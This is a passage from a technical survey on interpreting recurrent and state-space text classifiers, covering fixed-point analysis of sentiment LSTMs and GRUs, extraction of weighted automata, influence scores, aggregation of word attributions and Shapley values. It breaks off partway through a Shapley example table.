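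If we keep only the slowest mode and treat $\lambda_1$ as 1, a word changes the final state by $r_1 (\ell_1^\top J_{\text{inp}} x)$ wherever it appears. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call $\ell_1^\top J_{\text{inp}} x$ the input projection, and it gives each word a valence. They checked this with 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, chosen using a separate bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one weight per word and ignores order. At fixed points all along the line, the positive and negative words had input projections of opposite sign, and the neutral words had projections near zero. $r_1$ also matched the direction of the line.

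Multiplying by the output weights gives $w^\top r_1 (\ell_1^\top J_{\text{inp}} x)$, the word's contribution to the score. This is close to gradient × input, but it takes the gradient at a fixed point instead of at the text. The attribution is therefore global, and "good" has the same value in every review, even right after "not".

The approximation is good for one step but poor for a whole text. A single linearised step missed the LSTM's next state by about 10% of that state's length. These errors build up over many steps, and a classifier made from the linearised LSTM was much less accurate than the LSTM itself. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse, so the loss comes from the approximation rather than from linearity. The valences describe how the network responds to a word at a given point, but adding them up does not reproduce its decisions.

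The same mechanism appeared in almost every combination of architecture and dataset, although a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. Counting works well, so it is less surprising that the networks do it. On IMDb, the bag-of-words classifier reached 88.5%, ahead of all four recurrent networks. On Yelp, it reached 93.4% and the GRU reached 95.8%, a 2.4-point difference that counting can't explain.

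### Words that change how later words are read

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) examines why a GRU classifies Yelp reviews more accurately than a bag-of-words model. Shuffling the words in the reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 points, to roughly the bag-of-words level, so the GRU must use word order.

In the first experiment, a GRU was trained on a toy language in which "good" adds 1, "bad" subtracts 1, "extremely" doubles the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The network again formed a line attractor. Ordinary sentiment words moved the state along the line, while "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line. It stayed off for one word after "extremely" and four after "not", exactly as long as each effect should last.

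This suggested a way to find such modifiers in real text. Start from a point on the line, let the network read one word, and compare how sensitive it is to the next input before and after:

$$\Delta J_{\text{inp}} = J_{\text{inp}}\big|_{h^{\text{mod}}} - J_{\text{inp}}\big|_{h^*}$$

where $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the state after the word. Among the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp reviews, the change was large for "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". It was also large for some less obvious words, such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

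The effect of a modifier on a particular next word $x$ is $w^\top \Delta J_{\text{inp}} \, x$. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed it for 100 positive and 100 negative words. After "the", the values were near zero. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, and "not" did the reverse. Each value is the change in a word's effect, so in the toy language, where "good" counts +1 alone and −1 after "not", the value is −2. In this account, negation changes how the network reads the next word, whereas LRP attributed much of the effect to the negation itself.

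Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where modifiers moved the state, with negations on one side and intensifiers on the other. The deflection decayed with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other, so about 15% and 31% of it remained five words after a modifier. "Zero" and "five" moved the state only along the faster-decaying direction, which makes sense for phrases like "zero stars", where the number matters only for the next word.

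Removing the two directions from the hidden state at every step disrupted the effects of modifiers but left the counting intact, so the network does use these directions.

A word's position also has a small effect. The GRU's initial state lies off the line in a region that strengthens sentiment, as if every review began with "extremely". With this offset removed, the network classified 68 fewer test reviews correctly, a drop of 0.17 percentage points in accuracy. Sentiment words also have an extra effect that fades over about 50 words, so words near the end of a review count for more. Adding 50 blank tokens to each review let this effect fade and reduced the number of correct classifications by another 20.

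Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether these mechanisms explain the GRU's advantage by adding them to a bag-of-words classifier. After each modifier, the classifier applies extra word weights that fade exponentially. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifiers that rescale the usual weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| With separate weights after modifiers | 95.40 | 90.68 |
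| With emphasis at the start and end as well | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the full model closes about 90% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. IMDb is a weaker test because the GRU had almost no advantage over the bag of words there. The LSTM still leads the full model by 0.8 points on IMDb. Simple recurrent networks did not learn to use modifiers. Shuffling the words did not reduce their accuracy, and they scored "awesome" about the same with or without "not" before it.

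### More than two classes

A line can record the balance between two classes, but a news classifier has several. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* that a network with $N$ separate classes has fixed points spread over a shape with $N - 1$ dimensions. The shape is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four, with one corner per class. $N - 1$ dimensions are enough because the hidden state has to store only the differences between the class scores.

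In a network that sorted news into three classes, "football" moved the hidden state far towards the sports corner of the triangle, while most words barely moved it. Each word had a similar effect wherever the state was in the triangle, so word order had little influence. With more than two classes, a word's valence is therefore a vector that can point towards one corner or away from another.

The networks that predicted ratings from one to five stars used two dimensions, which correspond roughly to sentiment and intensity. Five separate classes would need four dimensions, and a single scale from bad to good would need one. Because the networks used two, "horrible" has a different effect from repeating "poor" several times, and "okay" counts as evidence for three stars instead of being ignored. The network also needed two dimensions when a text could be labeled "admiration", "approval", both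 or neither, because it had to decide on each label independently.

Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from the training data. They counted how often each word appeared in each class and used a singular value decomposition to find how many dimensions were needed to describe the counts. The network used the same number of dimensions, though strong regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, could reduce that number further.

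The rule does not hold for every task. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied networks that identify what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as playing music or checking the weather. With seven intents, the rule predicts six dimensions. A GRU and a simple network with 20 hidden units both needed four, an LSTM needed five, and the number varied with layer size.

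The fixed points also differed. One GRU with ten hidden units had five stable points and seven saddle points rather than a continuous surface. Saddle points attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. In their earlier study of the same task, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) showed that a saddle point separated each pair of stable points in this GRU. A word could then matter because it carries the state across a boundary, which is closer to Hao's automaton than to a counter. The difference may be due to length. A request like "Play twenties on Groove Shark" has only five words, so the network has little need to hold evidence in place.

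The 2026 study also covered requests for flight information, 74% of which have the same intent. The researchers measured how clearly the final states for each intent formed a separate cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also measured how closely the output weights for that intent pointed at the cluster's centre, where 1 is perfect alignment.

| Intent | Training examples | F1 score | Separation | Alignment |
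|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Quantity | 51 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Flight number | 12 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

For "flight number", the words move the state to a distinct region, but the output weights point in a different direction. An attribution that starts from the class score could therefore give those words little credit even though the hidden state distinguishes them. "Quantity" scores well on both measures but still has a low F1 score, so the measures don't explain every failure, although the test set has only three examples of that class.

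### Do Mamba's internal quantities give word scores?

Mamba computes a timestep $\Delta_t$ for each word, which controls how strongly the word changes the state:

$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t = \Delta_t W_B x_t$$

A larger timestep erases more of the old state and gives the new word more weight. For example, an entry that keeps 50% of its content at a timestep of 1 keeps 93% at 0.1 and 25% at 2.

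In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) compared these timesteps with how long people spend on each word. In a set of stories that readers saw one word at a time, the best layer explained 22% of the variance in reading times, compared with 21% for surprisal from GPT-2, a standard measure of how unexpected a word is. In eye-tracking data, the best layer explained only 4%.

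The timesteps measure how much a layer updates its state at a word, whether or not the output later depends on that update. They are not attributions, because they are always positive and have no target class, and Yamamoto and colleagues average them over all the channels of a layer. In many layers they were large at the start of a sentence, where the first word may be uninformative, such as "the".

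Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, come closer by following a word's effect on later outputs. For the word at position $k$, they add up the sizes of its effects on the current and all later outputs of a layer:

$$I(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{L} \left\lVert \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_k} \right\rVert_F$$

They call this the Influence Score, but it is unrelated to the influence score that Wei and colleagues derive from an automaton. Each derivative is the product of the word's input matrix and the transition matrices that follow, much like $(J_{\text{rec}})^k J_{\text{inp}}$. But taking the norm discards the sign, and the sum covers all the layer's outputs rather than one class's score, so a word could score highly by changing outputs that don't affect the decision.

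The paper's findings are also inconsistent. The abstract reports a strong bias towards recent tokens, but early tokens had more influence in all three models in the position experiment. The sum favours early tokens because more outputs come after them. The abstract also says that only one model ranked content words above function words, but the results section reports this for all three. Explaining a classification would require keeping the signs of the effects and tracing them to a single class score, as MambaLRP does.

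## How is a recurrent network turned into a weighted automaton?

An automaton is a much simpler machine than a recurrent network, with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Extraction means building an automaton that imitates a trained network, so that people can study the table instead of the network's weights. A weighted finite automaton suits text classifiers because it can spread its weight over several states at once. It also has a separate transition matrix for each word, which describes how that word tends to change the network's output.

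Researchers can extract an automaton by querying the network systematically until the automaton matches it, or by running the network on ordinary texts and counting the transitions between its states. Querying gives more exact results for small artificial languages, while counting works better with a vocabulary of thousands of words.

### Learning by asking questions

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which the researchers answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which string they differ. No practical method can answer the second question exactly for a recurrent network.

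Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, treat each region as a state, and look for a string on which this automaton and the proposed one disagree. Then they run the network on that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and search again.

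This method recovered the correct automaton for seven small benchmark languages in under two seconds each. It also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the search soon showed that it also accepted "25.net". The researchers could not extract a usable automaton from this LSTM, however. L\* does not tolerate noise, so the automaton keeps growing when a network has learned something irregular.

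A network may give slightly different probabilities after every string, and L\* would then need a new state each time. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) therefore treats two sets of probabilities as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance such as 0.1. The method worked well for small artificial languages, but for natural language, simple tables of short symbol sequences approximated the networks better.

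Large vocabularies also make extraction slow. Okudono, Waga and colleagues extracted automata for alphabets of 4 to 15 letters in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019). With 15 letters, their method usually ran for more than two hours, close to its limit of 10,000 seconds. L\* has to try every symbol from every state, so 40 states and a vocabulary of 20,317 words would require at least 812,680 strings.

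Two studies from 2024 applied questioning to transformers, again with small artificial languages. Transformers do not update a hidden state word by word, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracted an automaton from that network. The automata agreed with the transformer on 95% to 100% of strings for languages the transformer had learned, and on 69% to 76% for four of the five languages it had not learned.

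Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider the intermediate recurrent network unnecessary. They object that the automaton's states then correspond to regions of the recurrent network, not of the transformer. They used the transformer's activations just before the output layer as its state, and recovered the correct machine in 17 of 18 runs on six languages. On a seventh language, which requires checking whether a string has an odd number of ones, the transformers failed on long strings, and the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions only about half the time.

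### Counting how each word moves the output

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches on networks that predict the next symbol in ten benchmark languages. On average, automata built by questioning predicted the same symbol as the network 59% of the time, compared with 75% for automata built by counting. Counting was also about eight times faster, but questioning ranked the likely next symbols better on five of the ten languages.

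Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, adapted counting to text classifiers, and Wei and colleagues used nearly the same method in their 2023 work on explanation. The method runs an LSTM on every training text and records its class probabilities after each word. The k-means algorithm sorts these sets of probabilities into clusters, and each cluster becomes an abstract state. A separate state marks the start of a text. The researchers used 40 clusters for news titles on seven topics, and 20 for Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not toxic.

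The centre of a cluster, $\rho(\hat{s})$, is the average of the probabilities in it. This gives each state a readable meaning, such as "probably health, possibly US news".

Next comes the counting. For each word $\sigma$, the entry $\hat{T}_\sigma[i,j]$ is the number of times that reading the word took the output from state $i$ to state $j$. Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into transition probabilities:

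$$E_\sigma[i,j] = \frac{\hat{T}_\sigma[i,j]}{\sum_{k} \hat{T}_\sigma[i,k]}$$

The automaton scores a text $w_1 w_2 \dots w_n$ by multiplying the matrices of its words in order:

$$I \cdot E_{w_1} \cdot E_{w_2} \cdots E_{w_n} \cdot F$$

The row vector $I$ puts all the weight on the start state, and each matrix then redistributes it. $F$ contains the centres of the states, so the result is a weighted average of those centres, which gives a probability for each class.

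Zhang and colleagues show what such a matrix looks like for the word "health" in a news classifier. Their automaton had 42 states, and these are the entries for the three that mattered most in one title:

$$E_{\text{health}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.56 & 0.42 \\ 0 & 0.17 & 0.83 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The title was "recipes for health roasted leeks". After "recipes for", 89% of the weight was on the first state, where the most likely topic was US news. After "health", 54% was on the second state and 44% on the third. The probability of the health topic is 0.25 in the second state and 0.94 in the third, so the two states together give that topic a probability of about 0.55. The last row means that any weight already on the third state would stay there after another "health".

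Each word has the same matrix in every text, so context can affect how a word is processed only through the distribution over states. This is a serious restriction when the states come from class probabilities. The GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied stored "not" by moving its hidden state off the line that recorded the verdict. If such a move leaves the class probabilities unchanged, the automaton stays in the same state and processes the next word as if there had been no "not".

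Zhang and colleagues reduced this loss by combining each state with the one before it, which raised average agreement on the ten benchmarks from 75% to 83%. Clustering can also cause problems because k-means fixes the clusters before extraction begins and cannot detect when they are too coarse. When Weiss and colleagues tried k-means on networks that recognise balanced parentheses, even 100 clusters did not give a correct automaton.

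### Words with too little data

The formula for $E_\sigma$ fails if a word never occurred while the network was in state $i$. The row's total is then zero, and Wei and colleagues call this a missing row. They estimate how common the problem is from Zipf's law, which holds that the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. With $m$ different words and $N$ words in total, the median word occurs about

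$$\frac{2N}{m \ln m}$$

times. The news data have 20,317 different words and 205,927 in total, so the median word occurs about twice. It can therefore fill at most two of the 40 rows in its matrix.

The matrices have 812,680 rows in total, about four times the number of word occurrences in the data. Even if every occurrence filled a different row, about three quarters of the rows would be missing. A rule therefore has to supply most of the automaton's rows, so the choice of rule matters a great deal.

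Null filling sets missing rows to zero. This removes all the weight that reaches them, and later words can't restore it, so a title with one rare word may end with no score for any class. Uniform filling gives every state the same probability. This preserves the total weight, but it discards the evidence from earlier words and gives every rare word the same effect.

Wei and colleagues make two assumptions about missing rows. A word probably has a similar effect in states with similar class probabilities, and many words have little effect at all. Their rule combines the two:

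$$E_\sigma[i,j] = \beta \, \frac{\sum_k e^{-M[i,k]} \, \hat{T}_\sigma[k,j]}{\sum_l \sum_k e^{-M[i,k]} \, \hat{T}_\sigma[k,l]} + (1 - \beta) \, \delta_{i,j}$$

$M[i,k]$ is the distance between the centres of states $i$ and $k$, and $\delta_{i,j}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. With probability $\beta$, the automaton uses the word's observed transitions from other states, giving nearby states more weight. Otherwise it stays in its current state. The researchers chose $\beta$ using the share of observed transitions that stayed in the same state, and set it to 0.3 in the experiments.

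The distances have limited influence. Two sets of probabilities can be at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the factor $e^{-M}$ is always between 0.24 and 1. An observation from the most similar state therefore counts at most about four times as much as one from the most different state, and the rule mostly fills a row with the word's average behaviour.

A further adjustment applies to every row, including the observed ones. Wei and colleagues add a probability $\alpha$ of staying in the current state:

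$$\hat{E}_\sigma = \alpha I_n + (1 - \alpha) E_\sigma$$

Here $I_n$ is the identity matrix. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4 for news and 0.2 for toxic comments. The identity term is meant to preserve context by keeping part of the weight in place whatever the next word is. But this memory is short. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the weight that moved at the latest word makes up 60% of the distribution, while the weight that last moved five words earlier makes up only 0.6%. Older evidence can last longer only if the word matrices pass it on.

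### One matrix from counts to probabilities

Wei and colleagues work through an example with three states. Suppose one word has the counts

$$\hat{T}_\sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The word occurred four times in the first state, twice in the second and never in the third. Dividing the transition counts by these totals gives the rows (0.25, 0.75, 0) for the first state and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the second.

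The third row is missing. Let the first state be closer to the third than the second is, so that its distance factor is twice as large. The weighted counts are then

$$2 \times (1, 3, 0) + 1 \times (1, 1, 0) = (3, 7, 0)$$

which become (0.3, 0.7, 0) after division by 10. The first state supplies 80% of this estimate, because it has twice the distance factor and also twice as many observations. With $\beta = 0.5$, half of the row comes from the estimate and half from staying put, which gives (0.15, 0.35, 0.5). Setting $\alpha = 0.2$ then adds a little more staying to every row. The first two rows of the final matrix $\hat{E}_\sigma$ both come out as (0.4, 0.6, 0), and the third as (0.12, 0.28, 0.6).

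The same matrix can raise the probability of a class in some states and lower it in others. Suppose the three centres have probabilities of 0.30, 0.79 and 0.20 for "positive" in a two-class task. These values give the 2:1 distance factors used above. Reading the word raises the probability of "positive" from 0.20 to 0.38 in the third state and from 0.30 to 0.59 in the first, but lowers it from 0.79 to 0.59 in the second. The influence score averages over these cases to give each matrix a single set of class shifts.

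When a word occurs only once, that one observation determines its whole matrix under the rule. Suppose the word took the network to state $j$. With the news settings, every missing row except row $j$ then gives an 18% chance of moving to $j$ and an 82% chance of staying. Two such words that end in the same state therefore get almost identical matrices.

### Making more sentences

Adding text is another way to fill the rows. The added text needs no labels, because the researchers only need to know how the LSTM responds to it. In the 2023 version, Wei and colleagues replace each word, with probability 0.4, by one of its five nearest neighbours in an embedding. They then replace each remaining word, with probability 0.2, by a marker for unknown words, which leaves 48% of the words unchanged on average. "I really like this movie" might become "I [unknown] appreciate this movie", which adds an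 observation for the rarer word "appreciate" and one for unknown words.

A word's neighbour in an embedding may be its antonym, and replacing the word with it can produce a sentence that no longer fits its original label. This does less harm here than in training, because the LSTM's response to the altered sentence is still a real observation. The greater risk is that odd sentences produce responses that would be rare in real text.

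The 2022 version used a different rule, which gave the $i$-th most frequent word a probability of $1/(i+1)$ of being replaced. Common words were therefore replaced by their neighbours far more often than rare words were. Both versions report the same agreement after augmentation, so the results do not show which rule is better.

### How often the automaton agrees with the LSTM

Wei and colleagues measured how often the automaton and the LSTM chose the same class for a test text. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and at most about 0.69. Each of the last two rows in the table adds one step to the row above it.

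| Version | News, agreement | News, divergence | Toxic comments, agreement | Toxic comments, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null filling | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
| Uniform filling | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| Filling by similar states | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| With $\alpha$ | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
| With extra sentences | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

The filling rule raises agreement the most. On news, it adds 20 points over uniform filling, while the other two steps add 2 points each. Uniform filling also improves with those two steps, to 76% on news and 91% on toxic comments, so the filling rule's advantage shrinks to 8 and 3 points when both methods use them.

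Adding $\alpha$ improves the choice of class but makes the probabilities less accurate. It dampens every transition, including those after decisive words such as "health", so the automaton's probabilities change less than the LSTM's. Uniform filling gains 11 points from $\alpha$ on news, probably because without it the method discards the past at every missing row. The similar-states rule, which already keeps most of the weight in place, gains only 2 points.

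Filling by similar states worked best with a small $\beta$ and lost its advantage over uniform filling when $\beta$ was too large. Null and uniform filling got worse with more clusters, which leave more rows to fill, but filling by similar states remained better than both from 10 to 50 clusters. The full extraction took 85 seconds for news and 315 seconds for toxic comments, excluding LSTM training.

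### What can one conclude from 84% agreement?

At 84% agreement, the automaton and the LSTM choose different topics for about one news title in six. For toxic comments, they differ on about one in 17.

Even the automaton's agreement with the LSTM is weaker evidence than it seems. The news LSTM was right about 81% of the test titles. Any classifier with the same accuracy would agree with it on at least 62% of them, because both would be right about at least that many. For toxic comments, where the LSTM was right 90% of the time, the minimum is 80%. Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, so their agreement would probably be higher. Wei and colleagues compared their automaton only with versions that fill the rows differently. A comparison with a separately trained word-counting model would show how much of the agreement is specific to this LSTM.

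The measurement also covers only the end of each text, but the transition matrices describe single steps. An automaton could overstate the effect of one word, understate the effect of the next and still reach the right topic. Comparing its probabilities with the LSTM's after every word would test the matrices more directly.

The automaton probably fails most often on titles where word order matters or the decisive word is uncommon, because it keeps less context than the LSTM and depends on guesses for rare words. Wei and colleagues do not analyse which titles make up the one in six where it fails. Even perfect agreement on a test set would not guarantee agreement elsewhere, as the LSTM that accepted "25.net" shows.

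The automaton is therefore better for surveying the vocabulary than for explaining a single decision. A frequent word's matrix averages many of the LSTM's real responses, so errors on individual titles may have little effect on it. For a single title, it is safer to apply an attribution method to the LSTM itself. If the automaton gives a surprising result for a rare word, one can check it by putting the word into several new titles and running the LSTM on them.

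## How can each word get one score for the whole network?

In an automaton with 40 states, a word's transition matrix has 1,600 entries, which is too many to read for one word, let alone for the 20,317 words in the news data. Wei and colleagues reduce each matrix to one number per class, which they call the influence score. Another approach skips the automaton and averages a word's local attributions over many texts. Both approaches give global scores, like the valences that Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived from fixed points.

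### The influence score

When a word moves the automaton from state $i$ to state $j$, the average class probabilities change from $\rho(\hat{s}_i)$ to $\rho(\hat{s}_j)$. The influence score averages this change over the destinations, using the word's transition probabilities, and then over the starting states, using the frequency $u(\hat{s}_i)$ of each state in the data:

$$\text{IS}(\sigma) = \sum_{i} u(\hat{s}_i) \sum_{j} \hat{E}_\sigma[i,j] \, \big( \rho(\hat{s}_j) - \rho(\hat{s}_i) \big)$$

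The result has one entry per class. A positive entry means the word raises the probability of that class on average. The entries add up to zero because the class probabilities of every state add up to one, so no word can have a positive entry for every class.

This example takes as given the final matrix of the three-state automaton, with rows (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.12, 0.28, 0.6). It assumes the states now have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the first class.

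| State | Frequency | Probability before the word | Expected probability after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.66 | +0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.368 | +0.168 |

The score for the first class is

$$0.5 \times (-0.24) + 0.3 \times 0.16 + 0.2 \times 0.168 = -0.0384$$

This word changes the expected probability by 0.20 on average, but it looks neutral because the changes nearly cancel. It lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, as "but" might do in a review. Reporting the average size of the change next to the score would distinguish such words from those that have no effect.

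The score also depends on the texts. If the states had frequencies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the same matrix would give +0.084.

The probability $\alpha$ of staying in the current state, which Wei and colleagues add to every row, has no effect on the ranking. Staying put changes nothing, so the added term contributes zero and the rest shrinks by the same factor for every word:

$$\text{IS}(\sigma) = (1 - \alpha) \sum_{i} u(\hat{s}_i) \sum_{j} E_\sigma[i,j] \, \big( \rho(\hat{s}_j) - \rho(\hat{s}_i) \big)$$

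In the example, multiplying the unadjusted score of −0.048 by 0.8 gives −0.0384. In the news automaton, $\alpha$ is 0.4, so every score is 60% of its unadjusted value.

The rule for missing rows affects the ranking. With the news settings, a filled row moves at most 18% of its weight to other states, while an observed row can move up to 60%. This pulls the scores of rare words towards zero, which is reasonable with so little data. But the direction of a rare word's score can be misleading. For example, a surname might occur only once, at the end of a title about basketball, where the network predicts sport both before and after reading it. The filled rows then send weight from all the other states to this sport state, so the surname gets a positive score for sport although it changed nothing.

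### What the top words show

Wei and colleagues list the ten words with the highest influence score for each class of the news data:

| Class | Top words |
|---|---|
| Sport | players, lockout, rangers, sox, knicks, basketball, coach, bruins, champions, djokovic |
| World | libyan, pakistan, yemen, sudan, gaddafi, syrian, egypt, mubarak, syria, afghans |
| US | florida, county, wildfire, layoffs, massachusetts, mid-atlantic, wildfires, cpsc, firefighters, blagojevich |
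| Business | stocks, dollar, consumer, goldman, mortgage, wall, companies, rosneft, s&p, sec |
| Health | disease, crackers, cancer, asthma, patients, exercise, prevention, symptoms, therapy, obesity |
| Entertainment | idol, cannes, arthur, gotti, beaver, mccreery, mariah, lohan, baldwin, diana |
| Science and technology | 3ds, playstation, icloud, software, gmail, windows, tablets, linkedin, tablet, climate |

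They also plot the scores of single words across all seven classes. "Basketball" and "dollar" each have one high score, for sport and business respectively. "Apple" has two, for business and for science and technology. "Happy" has about the same score for every class, and since its scores add up to zero, they are all close to zero.

Most of the words fit their class. "Arthur" and "beaver" probably appear under entertainment because *Arthur* and *The Beaver* were 2011 films. Several of the other names were in the news that year. "Crackers" is harder to explain. The network may have learned it from a few titles about food, or the extraction may have scored it too high.

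The lists show only that the scores are plausible, though Wei and colleagues take them as confirmation that the score identifies the words the network relies on. Counting how often each word appears in each class of the training data would probably produce similar lists without using the network. The researchers do not report deleting the top words to see whether the LSTM changes its decisions, and they do not compare the ranking with another one. They do use the score to choose which words to replace when trying to mislead the LSTM, but every version of that experiment uses the same ranking, so it does not test the ranking.

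An obvious alternative that needs no automaton is to run the LSTM on the texts, record how its class probabilities change at each occurrence of a word, and average those changes. The surname at the end of the basketball title would get a score of about zero. If the influence score did no better than this average in a deletion test, there would be little reason to extract an automaton just to rank words.

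### Averaging local attributions

Both the influence score and this simpler average measure the change in the prediction right after a word. They miss what happens later, when the network may forget the word or use it to interpret the next one. A local attribution credits the word with its share of the final decision, and averaging over all $N_w$ occurrences of a word $w$ gives a global score:

$$\bar{R}_c(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{\text{occurrences of } w} R_c$$

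where $R_c$ is the word's attribution for class $c$ at one occurrence.

In 2017, Arras and colleagues made word lists from local scores for their film-review LSTM. They explained all 2,210 test sentences with "very positive" as the target class and ordered the words by relevance. These are the top and bottom five for each method:

| Method | Most relevant | Least relevant |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | funnier, charm, polished, gorgeous, excellent | wrong, n't, forgettable, shame, little |
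| Squared gradient | broken-down, wall, execution, lackadaisical, milestone | into, what, that, a, do |

LRP separates praise from criticism, while the unsigned squared gradient puts "broken-down" at the top for "very positive" and function words at the bottom. The LRP list is also imperfect, with "screen" and "wall" in its top ten. The network may really respond strongly to "wall", since it ranks high with both methods.

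Arras and colleagues do not describe any averaging, so one extreme occurrence may be enough to put a word on the list. This matters for words like "n't", whose relevance changed sign depending on the next word. The list shows "n't" only as strong evidence against "very positive". The researchers' deletion test supports the scores within each sentence, but it did not test the lists.

How we combine local scores can change the ranking of words. Suppose "the" has an average score of 0.01 over 5,000 occurrences and "superb" has an average of 2 over 20. "The" ranks higher if we add the scores, with 50 against 40, and "superb" ranks higher if we average them. But averaging would also rank a word that occurs only once, with a score of 3, above both.

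*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) compares several such rules for anchors, which are words that mostly keep the prediction the same when the rest of the text changes. For classifiers with two classes, the best rule was to divide a word's total importance by its number of occurrences. Another rule, for classifiers with more classes, lowers the scores of rare words and of words whose importance is spread over many classes. It would lower the score of "apple", although the network may rely on the word heavily in both business and technology news.

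*Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) rescales the scores so that every document counts equally, keeps only the top words of correctly classified documents, and averages those scores for each word and class. To deal with noise, it repeats the whole process with new random splits of the data and newly trained classifiers, and discards words that don't reappear often enough. This is sensible for finding out what characterises a class of texts, but less suitable for examining one particular network, because the discarded words may be the ones that this network learned by accident. Keeping only top words can also inflate a word's average score. A word that scores 0.8 in one document and zero in nine others averages 0.08, but if the nine zeros are dropped, it averages 0.8.

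Researchers used averaged or summed scores of this kind before they applied LRP to LSTMs. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (2017) describes earlier work that combined a convolutional network's LRP scores across test documents to find the relevant words for each class. The paper itself uses a linear classifier, which is much faster to train.

Averaging requires a modest amount of computation for an LSTM. The news data have 20,000 training titles and seven classes, so LRP would need 20,000 forward passes and 140,000 backward passes. The average would come from the LSTM itself, so it would not depend on how well an automaton approximates the LSTM. Like the influence score, it would still hide effects that cancel each other out.

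### Shapley values and the missing words

An average is only as good as the local scores that go into it, and attribution methods divide credit in different ways. Shapley values offer a standard rule. Let $S$ be a set of positions whose words we keep, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only those words are known. For a text of $n$ words, the Shapley value of the word at position $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

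The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the output when we add that word, taken over every order in which the words could be added. The words' values add up to the difference between the output with all the words and the output with none.

The formula doesn't specify what to put in place of the missing words. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, analyse three common choices:

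$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{baseline:} \quad & v(S) = f(x_S; z^{\text{ref}}_{\bar{S}}) \\
\text{interventional:} \quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}_z \big[ f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) \big] \\
\text{conditional:} \quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}_z \big[ f(z) \mid z_S = x_S \big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the kept words and $\bar{S}$ for the remaining positions. The baseline form fills those positions from one fixed reference text. The interventional form fills them from a random text $z$ and averages over many such texts, whether or not the new words fit the kept ones. The conditional form averages only over texts that contain the kept words in the same positions.

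To see the difference, suppose half of all texts are "Hong Kong" and half are "New York", and a model outputs 1 if the second word is "Kong" and 0 otherwise. We explain the model's output for "Hong Kong", with "New York" as the reference text.

| Form | No words known | Only "Hong" known | Only "Kong" known | Score of "Hong" | Score of "Kong" |
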